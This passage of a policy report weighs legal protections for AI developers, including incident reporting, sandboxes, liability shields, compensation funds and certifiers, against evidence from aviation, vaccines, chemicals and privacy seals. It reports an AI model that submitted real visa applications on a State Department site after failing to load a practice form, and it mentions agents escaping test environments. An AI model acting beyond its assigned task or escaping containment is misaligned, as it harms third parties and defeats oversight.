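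A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force is putting the accord into practice. Its chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards.

The task force's first test was an incident at Anthropic. A model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form could not load the copy, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic reported the episode itself.

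The task force responded in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did not identify a law requiring such reports or specify a punishment. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

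At that meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Adopting its charter also started a 120-day period for the task force to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training.

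When Anthropic reported its own model's behaviour, the government responded by publicly warning the whole industry. Companies may report less if they conclude that reporting is more likely to bring trouble than staying silent. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. That makes a promise of leniency more valuable to a company that comes forward.

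### What the task force did in November

Reports of the task force's 12 November meeting disagree about whether it offered AI developers such a promise. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, says the task force recommended that agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report serious incidents.

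The Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, based on a statement from the administration, instead describes legal relief for infrastructure operators, and only as a subject of discussion. Members discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

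Reuters is the more reliable source. Emergent also dates the meeting to 14 November, two days after it took place. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, likewise treats standards for developers and relief for infrastructure operators as separate ideas. The public evidence therefore does not show that the task force recommended protection for AI developers in November, although officials may have said more in private.

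On 7 December, the White House followed with a memo to agencies about reporting cyber threats. Stan (2026) reports in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* that agencies have 12 months to encourage companies to share information voluntarily, including about incidents they have no duty to disclose. The agencies are expected to propose ways to reduce the liability that a report can bring. Companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report.

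The memo is aimed particularly at sectors such as power, water, health and transport, according to *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (The News International, 2026). But the instruction quoted in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) covers "cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting" in general. An AI developer that reported a hack by one of its agents might therefore benefit, depending on what agencies decide, but one that reported dangerous medical advice from its model probably would not.

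The memo is also weaker than a statute. It only starts a review, so a company that reported an incident the day after the memo was issued could not count on any particular relief. An agency can promise not to seek fines, but it cannot stop injured people or state attorneys general from suing. A company that wants protection from those lawsuits needs Congress to act, or has to rely on the 2015 Act for as long as it lasts.

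*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) suggests that Congress could also require AI companies to report incidents. This requirement would cover companies that no amount of leniency would persuade to report voluntarily. It could still include some protection for the reports, because a company that fears the consequences of reporting has reason to interpret the duty narrowly and write as little as possible.

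### Sandboxes in the European Union

Incident reports describe past failures. In a regulatory sandbox, officials watch a product while the company is still testing it, and the company gets some relief from the rules in return.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. A company agrees on a testing plan with the national authority, which gives guidance and can stop the test if it finds serious risks that cannot be reduced enough. At the end, the company receives a report on what it did and learned. Regulators must count this report in the company's favour when it later seeks approval for its product.

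Under Article 57(12), the authorities may not fine the company for violating the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. If regulators responsible for other laws, such as data protection, actively took part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance, they cannot fine the company under those laws either. But the company remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to other people.

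Suppose a startup tests an AI system that ranks job applicants, and the authority approves its method for checking the system for bias. If the method turns out to violate the Act, the startup pays no fine. A rejected applicant with a valid discrimination claim could still seek damages. The applicant therefore loses little under this arrangement, and the government learns of problems it might otherwise have missed.

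Spain opened a pilot sandbox before the Act's rules for high-risk systems applied, and selected 12 AI systems for it in April 2025. The companies did not yet face fines under those rules, so protection from fines cannot have been what attracted them. They were probably more interested in the free advice and a head start on compliance. Officials can learn something about each of the 12 products, but the sample is too small to show whether sandboxes make AI safer.

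### American sandboxes

Utah created its AI sandbox in 2024. A company negotiates an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The agreement can reduce fines or give the company time to fix a violation before the state penalises it. The original law allowed agreements of up to a year, with one extension. Any legal requirement that the agreement does not expressly change still applies.

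Few companies have joined. One of the first was ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The office was studying mental-health chatbots at the same time, and its work helped shape the 2025 law that gives their makers a defence if they file a safety policy. The state's main gain from the trial may therefore have been knowledge it used to write rules for everyone.

A more ambitious trial began in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class alone. This limits how many patients a systematic mistake could put at risk, but it may miss rare errors, since an error that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear in 250 renewals.

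Relief from a specific rule helps Doctronic much more than a smaller fine would, because the rule would otherwise keep its product off the market. A state sandbox has little to offer a frontier developer like OpenAI unless it wants to enter a licensed profession such as medicine, because no American law stops it from releasing a general-purpose chatbot.

The Texas programme, part of the AI law that took effect in January 2026, offers broader relief for longer. A company can test an AI system for up to 36 months, with a possible extension. It must send the state quarterly reports on how the system performs and what risks the company has found. During the test, neither the attorney general nor state agencies can punish the company for breaking a rule that the state has waived. The state cannot waive the AI law's own bans, such as the one on building AI to encourage self-harm.

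### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Ted Cruz introduced a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. It would let an AI company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder the company. The company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and explain how it would reduce them. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten years.

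The office would send each request to the agency responsible for the regulation. If the agency did not respond in time, under the bill its silence would count as agreement. If it refused, the company could appeal to the White House office. Officials with no medical expertise could then overrule the Food and Drug Administration's doctors if, for example, a company wanted to skip a requirement for a diagnostic tool. Supporters can reply that agencies have little reason to approve anything new, because people blame them for harmful products far more than for useful ones that never appear.

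A ten-year waiver is also hard to justify as a trial. Utah originally limited waivers to two years, including the extension, which forced the state to decide whether the ordinary rule should change. A company with a ten-year waiver could build a business on an exemption that its competitors did not have.

Waiving a federal regulation would not by itself bar a negligence claim under state law, so an injured patient could probably still sue. But winning might be harder, because breaking a safety regulation can establish negligence, and a company with a waiver would not have broken it. The company could also tell the jury that the federal government had approved its plan. Congress has not passed the bill.

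## What similar protections did in other industries

Most AI laws that offer legal protection are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. American legislators have offered similar protection to companies that sell security equipment, implant materials, small aircraft and vaccines, and researchers have studied some of the results. Researchers have also studied voluntary schemes for chemical companies and websites. Members of these schemes got less legal protection but had similar opportunities to break their promises.

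### Does protection attract companies and investment?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies selling security products had reason to fear that a single failure to stop a terrorist would bankrupt them. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to keep these companies in the market. The Act limits the lawsuits that sellers can face after a terrorist attack if the Department of Homeland Security has approved their products or services. In its rule implementing the Act, the Department of Homeland Security (2006) called these protections "critical incentives" for developing anti-terrorism technology.

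The department grants two levels of approval. Victims can sue a seller with the lower level, designation, only in federal court, and can recover no more than the liability insurance the department requires the seller to carry. The higher level, certification, adds a presumption that the seller qualifies for a defence meant for government contractors. *Safety Act Designation*, PSPA's guide to the programme, explains that the seller pays nothing if that defence succeeds.

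Companies have made heavy use of the Act. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that the Department of Homeland Security had approved more than 1,000 technologies after 15 years. The department approved another 75 in 2025, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*. It uses the word "technology" broadly, and its *Approved Technologies* list includes bomb-sniffing dog teams, the security programme at the Colorado Rockies' baseball stadium, the protective design of a San Francisco office tower, and a professional association's standards for private security firms.

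These figures have no comparison group, and a baseball stadium needs guards and cameras whether or not the government limits its liability. Approvals generally last about five years, so some of the 1,000 may be renewals. The count shows that companies will go through a government review to get protection they value, but not how much extra security the public got in return.

The review is probably one reason sellers seek the protection. Officials examine each product, so sellers know before any attack whether they are protected. Under Illinois SB 3444, by contrast, an AI developer would have learned in court, after a disaster, whether its safety protocol had met the bill's conditions.

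The SAFETY Act was first tested in court after a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas music festival in October 2017, firing into the crowd from the Mandalay Bay hotel, which MGM Resorts owned. Survivors sued MGM for negligence. In July 2018 MGM sued survivors in Nevada and California, arguing that the Act protected it because its security contractor at the festival had the department's approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018).

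According to CLM, an association of insurance claims professionals, MGM's theory was that the Act allows victims to sue only the seller of an approved service, so MGM, as the buyer, would owe them nothing. But PSPA's guide notes that users of an approved product remain responsible for their own negligence. Another difficulty was that the department had not designated the shooting a terrorist attack, according to the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting*. Brian Finch, a lawyer at the firm Pillsbury, told the journal that MGM was applying the Act far too broadly.

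MGM said that federal court would give victims a faster resolution. A survivors' group replied that the company was "re-victimizing them", according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018). More than 4,400 people brought claims, and MGM settled virtually all of them, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, by its law firm, Munger, Tolles & Olson. The settlement came to $800 million, and no court decided whether the Act covered MGM.

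An AI statute could lead to the same dispute. If a hospital chain buys a certified developer's model and uses it carelessly, the chain may argue that the developer's certificate protects it too. Legislators can prevent this by specifying who is protected, as California legislators did in May 2025 when they limited SB 813's presumption to developers.

Medical implants provide better evidence about investment, because researchers could compare them with devices that lawsuits against suppliers did not affect. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay. After seeing this, many other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of any kind of implant.

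*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It left out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials, and not just a loss of interest in implants, caused much of the decline.

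Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects companies that supply raw materials and parts for implants if they take no part in designing or making the implant and what they supply is not itself defective. It excludes the silicone in breast implants (Walter and Richards, 1999, *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*). Four or five years after the Act passed, implant patenting had recovered to its earlier level relative to other devices.

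Galasso and Luo call this part of their analysis illustrative and do not claim that the Act caused the recovery. Implant makers had also found substitute materials and promised to cover their suppliers' legal costs. The evidence that the lawsuits harmed innovation is therefore stronger than the evidence that the immunity helped it.

The implant case, in which liability reduced innovation, may be unusual. Galasso and Luo discuss two earlier large studies, one of them their own, which found that liability tends to increase innovation. In one, large companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. In the other, medical device patenting fell in states that had limited doctors' malpractice liability. A likely reason is that the fear of lawsuits makes people willing to pay for safer products. Implants were different because medical sales were a tiny part of the suppliers'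 business, so the suppliers could give them up.

Galasso and Luo think AI could develop the same problem, since large companies supply general-purpose models to small ones that might go bankrupt after an accident. If a startup built a medical assistant on OpenAI's model, injured many patients and went bankrupt, the patients would sue OpenAI, which might then stop selling to medical startups.

A law copied from the 1998 Act would help OpenAI only in some of these cases. DuPont's polymer was a passive ingredient, whereas a language model writes the advice that patients receive. The law would protect OpenAI if the startup had removed the model's safeguards, but probably not if the model had confused two drugs. The Act also required no extra safety work from suppliers, so the study cannot show whether companies would accept audits in return for immunity.

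### Does safety rise or fall?

Accidents in small aircraft fell after Congress limited lawsuits against manufacturers, even though economic theory predicts that a company will take less care once injured people cannot sue it.

Small planes last for decades, and in the early 1990s people could still sue Cessna or Piper over planes built in the 1940s. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes, and Piper had gone bankrupt. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old. Cessna and Piper resumed production soon afterwards.

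In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the Act, allowing for the effects of age and model. A plane had about a 0.7% chance of an accident each year, and the loss of the right to sue reduced that chance by about 11%. The result was almost the same for planes that reached the age limit after 1994. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the Act had passed in 1987 and, as expected, found no effect. The version published in 2012 put the reduction at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

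Accidents seem to have declined because pilots and owners became more careful when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. They flew less at night, filed more flight plans, wore seat belts more often and had their planes inspected more regularly. It is less clear which accidents they avoided. The 2008 version of the paper shows a decline only in minor accidents, and an implausibly large one, while the published version also shows a decline in some major accidents.

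Protection from lawsuits could not make the manufacturers less careful with these planes, because the planes had left the factory at least 18 years earlier. Helland and Tabarrok chose this case because it let them measure the behaviour of users alone. They do not test whether protected manufacturers would design less safe planes. This is the main worry with AI, because a developer keeps updating its models and decides how carefully to test the next one.

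The finding about users could apply to the RISE Act, which would protect developers when professionals rely on their products. A doctor who could not share the cost of a mistake with the developer would have more reason to check the model's advice. But pilots have unusually strong reasons to be careful because their own lives are usually at risk, and they have plenty of official safety information. Helland and Tabarrok doubt that consumers elsewhere would respond the same way.

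Congress also let people who could do nothing to prevent a crash keep their right to sue. According to AVweb's *GARA*, people on the ground and passengers on medical flights can still sue over an old plane, and a manufacturer loses its protection if it knowingly concealed a danger from the aviation regulator. SB 3444 would have done roughly the reverse by limiting claims over the deaths of bystanders in a disaster.

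The closest AI equivalent of an 18-year-old plane is an old open-weight model that people have downloaded and that its developer can no longer change. A time limit on lawsuits over such models would barely weaken precautions today, but a developer might take less care with a new model if the limit came only a year or two after release.

The Oregon study concerns a narrower protection, a safe harbour for doctors who follow clinical guidelines. According to the State of Oregon's report, a task force had chosen this as one of three malpractice reforms to examine. The state could not cap damages for pain and suffering without changing its constitution.

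*Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014) examined malpractice claims that closed between 2002 and 2009 to see how each would have ended if a safe harbour had protected doctors who followed guidelines. The result would have changed in the doctor's favour in only 1% of claims, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*. A safe harbour changes the result only when a guideline covers the treatment and the doctor followed it but would otherwise have lost, and few cases meet all these conditions.

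A protection this narrow takes little away from patients, but it also gives doctors little reason to change what they do. In the earlier hospital example, lowering the AI developer's chance of losing the $2 billion lawsuit from 30% to 29% would save it $200,000 a year, far less than the $5 million cost of joining an arrangement. AI developers might benefit even less often than doctors, because few guidelines specify what a careful developer should do.

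The researchers thought the safe harbour could do more for patient safety, by encouraging doctors to follow guidelines. This is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because Oregon's law had not changed. The researchers re-decided old cases and could not observe doctors responding to a new incentive. The evidence on cybersecurity defences in Ohio and other states has the same gap.

Chemical companies in the Responsible Care programme made promises much like those of AI companies. The industry's main American trade association created the programme in 1989, when the public still remembered the leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that had killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt codes containing more than 100 management practices. But companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, nobody outside checked the results, and the association did not expel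 anyone for failing. The legal benefit was small, because a member could tell a court that it had followed accepted practice, but so could any other company.

King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, so members could point to real progress even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

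Later researchers tried harder to account for companies choosing whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) looked at pollution again, and *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) looked at accidents. The programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested whether this reduced accidents.

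| Study | Sample | Comparison | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Non-members | Pollution fell more slowly, but not significantly so in the stricter test |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Similar plants of non-members | 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Similar plants of non-members | 69.3% fewer accidents |
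| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Non-members, before and after compulsory certification | No significant change in accidents |

So the same two researchers found that membership made pollution worse and accidents rarer. One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms other people. A company would then follow the safety codes, which benefit it, and neglect the pollution codes. If this is right, a voluntary AI scheme might do more to prevent the theft of a developer's models than to prevent criminals from misusing them against other people.

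The size of both effects is uncertain. With a different statistical method, the reduction in accidents was less than a quarter as large. An earlier version of the pollution study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no change on average, and an increase of 7–9% only in some tests. None of the pollution results suggests that the programme reduced its members' pollution.

Certification had no statistically significant benefit, which is discouraging for schemes that rely on private AI auditors, such as California's. It may still have had a modest benefit, but companies had to pay for the certificates either way. The certifiers mainly examined how companies managed safety. An AI auditor that checked only whether a developer had procedures for testing its models might be just as ineffective, because it could miss a test that recorded dangerous answers as refusals.

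King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. Its members know that a federal regulator can act on what the inspectors find. The institute twice showed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Nuclear operators also had less to lose by cooperating, since regulation limited competition between them. Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, but they compete fiercely.

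### Do certifiers check, and are victims paid?

TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. It promised to review every certified site each year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit after it became for-profit. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, which is less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped.

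The FTC's case concerned TRUSTe's own conduct, not whether the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others. The economist Benjamin Edelman had already tested that in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), using safety ratings from a company that scanned websites for dangers such as malicious downloads and spam. He found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a competitor with stricter requirements, were slightly safer than average.

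A website with a doubtful reputation has more to gain from a seal, so if the certifier checks little, such sites will be the most eager to buy one. Edelman's result therefore does not mean that the seal made websites worse. The dirtier chemical companies may have joined Responsible Care because they too had more to gain. If an AI certificate also blocked lawsuits, it would especially attract companies that expected to be careless. This matters less for OpenAI or Google, whose customers can judge them by their record, than for the many small companies that build products on their models.

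TRUSTe's ordinary seals gave websites no special legal protection, but its programme for children's sites did. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, the FTC can approve private programmes with their own privacy rules. A website that follows an approved programme's rules is deemed to comply with the FTC's rule. Because private certifiers run these programmes, they are one of the closest existing models for AI certification.

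Oversight of these certifiers has been slow. In 2017 TRUSTe paid New York $100,000 after the state's attorney general alleged that it had failed to check many children's web pages properly for tracking software. The FTC did not remove a programme from its approved list until 2021, about 20 years after it approved the first ones. Its staff had warned that the programme, run by a company called Aristotle, might not be monitoring its members well enough.

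In *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 children's apps and found no clear sign that apps from certified developers protected privacy better than others. This is more direct evidence than a count of penalties because they observed what the apps did with children's data. However, it does not show how the same developers would have behaved without certification.

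This history is a bad sign for Ball's plan, which relies on the threat that a lenient certifier will lose its licence. In the earlier example, a developer would save money by choosing a lenient certifier unless the chance of revocation was above about 17% a year. Between three and seven children's privacy programmes operated at any one time in those two decades, so the FTC removed roughly 1% of them a year. Some of the others may have deserved to keep their approval, but this record would not have made a certifier very afraid of losing its own.

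Unlike these privacy schemes, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program compensates people who are harmed. It is the best-known American example of immunity combined with a fund. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines led several manufacturers to leave the market, and Congress worried about shortages. Under a 1986 law, a person injured by a covered vaccine must apply to the programme before suing the manufacturer. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents.

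Applicants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury appears on an official table and began within a stated time after the vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. For other injuries, applicants must prove causation. The programme covers medical costs and lost earnings but limits compensation for pain and suffering to $250,000. It also generally pays applicants' lawyers, even when a claim fails, if the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

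An applicant who rejects the programme's decision can still sue, but only on limited grounds. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that the 1986 law bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. Courts therefore put little pressure on manufacturers to improve their designs, and the public depends mostly on the Food and Drug Administration to ensure that designs are safe. The agency must approve each vaccine before anyone can sell it.

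By 2025 the programme had paid more than 10,000 applicants about $5 billion in total. Congress had hoped for quick decisions, but the Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years. Investment seems to have benefited. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, who found 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines after three policy changes that made existing vaccines more profitable. The immunity for manufacturers was one of the three changes, so it accounts for only part of the increase.

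A compensation fund can also leave most applicants with nothing. Manufacturers of COVID-19 vaccines got immunity under a different law, and injured people had to apply to a separate programme that had a one-year deadline, did not cover lawyers' fees and allowed no appeal to a court. By 2025 it had received more than 10,000 COVID-19 claims and paid fewer than 100. Many of the rejected claims may have been weak or late, but an injured person's chances still depended heavily on which of the two programmes Congress had assigned the vaccine to.

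AI companies could pay into a similar fund, perhaps through a small charge on the use of their models. It would work best for injuries that experts can recognise and list in advance, such as an overdose that follows a chatbot's advice. A vaccine injury usually appears within days or weeks, in a patient whose records name the vaccine, but the patients in the hospital example might never find out which company's model wrote the malware. Their $2 billion in losses would equal about two-fifths of what the vaccine programme paid out in more than 35 years.

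### Why these results say little about rare disasters

Helland and Tabarrok could detect an 11% change because small planes crash often. The aircraft they studied had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone. Nobody could measure the effect of immunity on AI catastrophes this way. If a legal protection made developers careless enough to double the chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from about 95% to about 90%. Legislators would probably see no catastrophe in that decade either way, and might conclude that the protection was harmless.

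Companies have different reasons to prevent small and large harms. A chemical company that has an accident every few years pays for the repairs, loses working days and learns which precautions help. A frontier developer may lack such experience because it may never have caused a catastrophe. Immunity could also weaken precautions less for the largest disasters than for ordinary accidents, because a developer that cannot pay for all the damage already has too little to fear from lawsuits.

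Evidence that a programme reduces one kind of harm may not show whether it reduces or increases another. Responsible Care seems to have reduced ordinary plant accidents, but no American plant in the study had a disaster on the scale of Bhopal, which had led the industry to create the programme, so the study could not measure its effect on such disasters. Similarly, an AI certifier might reduce the number of chatbots that give bad medical advice while missing a model that can help design a biological weapon, because the two dangers require different tests and experts.

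The SAFETY Act is the only one of these programmes that Congress designed for rare and very large harms. It has produced many approvals and one disputed case, which was settled, so even for this programme nobody knows whether protected companies have become more or less careful.

Researchers could study near misses instead, such as AI agents that escape from a test environment without doing much damage. These are already common enough to count. But a company that received protection for reporting near misses would probably report more of them, so the number of reports could rise even as its models became safer.

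## How these bargains can weaken accountability, and proposed safeguards

Legislators will probably have to decide whether to protect AI companies from lawsuits before anyone can measure how the protection affects the risk of a disaster. They can add safeguards in case it does harm, but most safeguards make joining less attractive. In the hospital example, immunity was worth $6 million a year to the developer and joining cost $5 million. The developer will stay out if the safeguards cost it more than the remaining $1 million a year.

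### Injured people who get nothing

Immunity leaves victims to bear losses caused by someone else's carelessness. Its defenders can reply that many victims would lose in court anyway. The hospitals and patients have a 30% chance of winning their $2 billion claim, and by the estimate Ball cites, victims receive only about half of what defendants pay. Suing would therefore bring them about $300 million per attack on average. A fund that paid them that amount after every attack, without a lawsuit, would leave them no worse off on average and could pay them years sooner.

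However, someone has to finance the fund. With a 1% yearly chance of an attack, the payments would average $3 million a year. If the developer had to contribute that much, it would stay out unless the other costs of joining fell from $5 million to $3 million.

Legislators could instead exclude some harms from the protection, ideally those to bystanders rather than customers. A bank that buys an AI system can negotiate a warranty or choose another supplier, but the hospitals' patients had no dealings with the developer. Congress made a similar distinction when it limited manufacturers' liability for old aircraft but let people on the ground keep their right to sue. However, the largest potential claims against frontier developers come from bystanders, so a protection that excluded those claims would be worth almost nothing to the developer in the hospital case.

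When legal protection excludes gross negligence, companies remain liable for extreme carelessness. A developer that expects to behave reasonably well usually gives up little by accepting this exclusion, and victims keep their claims against the worst offenders. The exclusion does not help people hurt by ordinary carelessness.

Compulsory insurance addresses a different risk, that a company cannot pay the damages it owes. It can work with a damages cap but makes little sense with full immunity, which leaves no liability to insure. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. One of his models is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, and in return caps their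 total liability.

Requiring only members to buy insurance gives developers another reason not to join, but requiring every developer to buy it makes legal protection more valuable, because protection lowers the premium. For example, a developer with only $500 million in assets had an expected liability of $1.5 million a year, so it had little use for immunity. If the law made it insure against the full $2 billion claim, its premium would be at least $6 million.

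Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that some have started to exclude them from their policies, although startups and specialist insurers are trying to offer that coverage. If nobody would insure a small developer, compulsory insurance would in effect ban it from the market.

### Facts that never come out

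A lawsuit can also show the public what happened inside a company. When Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company responded that GPT-4o had passed its safety tests, and discovery gave the parents a way to check that claim. They would have lost it if a judge had dismissed their case because OpenAI belonged to a voluntary arrangement.

Lawsuits reveal less than this example suggests. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) point out in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation into what went wrong. Settlements are also often confidential.

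A legislature could separate investigating an accident from deciding who pays for it. After an American plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings. Plaintiffs cannot use the board's conclusions about the cause in a damages suit, but they can generally use the facts its investigators gathered. An AI law could bar some lawsuits but still require members to preserve their test records, hand them to public investigators after a serious accident, and let victims read the results. State attorneys general could also keep their power to seek penalties.

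This safeguard should deter few companies from joining, since a company outside the arrangement already faces public investigators, and discovery if someone sues. A company that refused to join because of it would presumably want secrecy as well as protection from damages, and the public has no reason to grant it secrecy.

Access to records also makes the exclusion for gross negligence more useful. If investigators published an email in which a manager dismissed a warning about the filter, the hospitals could cite it in their complaint and ask the judge to let the case continue.

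### Standards that fall behind known dangers

In *T.J. Hooper*, the court held that careful tug owners should have carried radios even though most did not. A safe harbour prevents courts from requiring more than the existing standard in this way, so a company can rely on an old standard even after everyone in the industry knows it is inadequate.

AI rules can become outdated quickly. Several proposed or enacted rules identified frontier models by the scale of their training, but Ball notes that many of these thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. He would rather regulate the company than the model. That settles who has to follow the standard, but someone still has to keep it up to date.

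Suppose a standard from early 2026 requires developers to test a model's answers but doesn't cover what its agents do in a test environment. After the escapes that summer, every developer knows about the danger. A developer that tests only the answers still meets the standard, so it keeps its legal protection if one of its agents escapes and attacks a hospital.

Juries are also slow, though. A verdict may come years after the accident and concern a model the company has since replaced, and another jury may disagree with it. A group of experts could revise a standard within weeks. But members who already have protection gain nothing from a stricter standard, so the experts need to be able to tighten it without their consent.

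Requiring a company to prove that it followed its certifier's rules does not solve this problem, but it does prevent a certificate alone from protecting the company. The first AI version of California's SB 813 would have protected a certified company even if it had ignored those rules. A better law would require the company to show that it had run the required tests properly and acted on the results. This would make the protection less certain, because the company would have to prove its case after a disaster, when the victims' lawyers would look for any step it missed.

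To deal with outdated standards, a legislature could withdraw protection for a danger after a public warning. If officials announced that agents were escaping from a common type of test environment, members could have 60 days to respond before losing protection for that danger. The deadline would apply whether or not a company had investigated the problem. This would be better than withdrawing protection only for dangers that a company knew about and failed to address, which would give companies another reason not to look for dangers. Ketan Ramakrishnan has the same worry about punitive damages.

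### Companies that help write the test

AI companies have tried to shape the laws that would govern them. The sponsor of Illinois SB 3444 called the bill an OpenAI initiative. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

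In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), a coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to have the government, rather than companies, set binding safety standards. The coalition also wants Congress to make independent audits compulsory and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

Excluding companies completely from drafting would be a mistake, because they know their models best and outsiders working alone might require expensive tests that measure nothing useful. The EU had independent experts draft its code of practice, and most of the leading Western developers still signed it. Independent drafting therefore does not seem to deter many companies when the code is backed by a binding law.

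The private companies that apply the standard also need oversight, because they earn fees from the developers they assess and pay nothing if one of those developers' models causes a disaster. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* contrasts this with car insurance. Insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars prevent them, and they want its ratings to be accurate. Nobody in the certification schemes has a similar financial interest, so the article proposes creating one by requiring developers to carry liability insurance.

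Letting victims sue careless certifiers would have a similar effect. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found that the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in its checks on a company that made faulty breast implants, which allowed women with the implants to seek compensation. These damages fall on the careless certifier, whereas Ball's collective revocation also hurts the certifier's careful clients.

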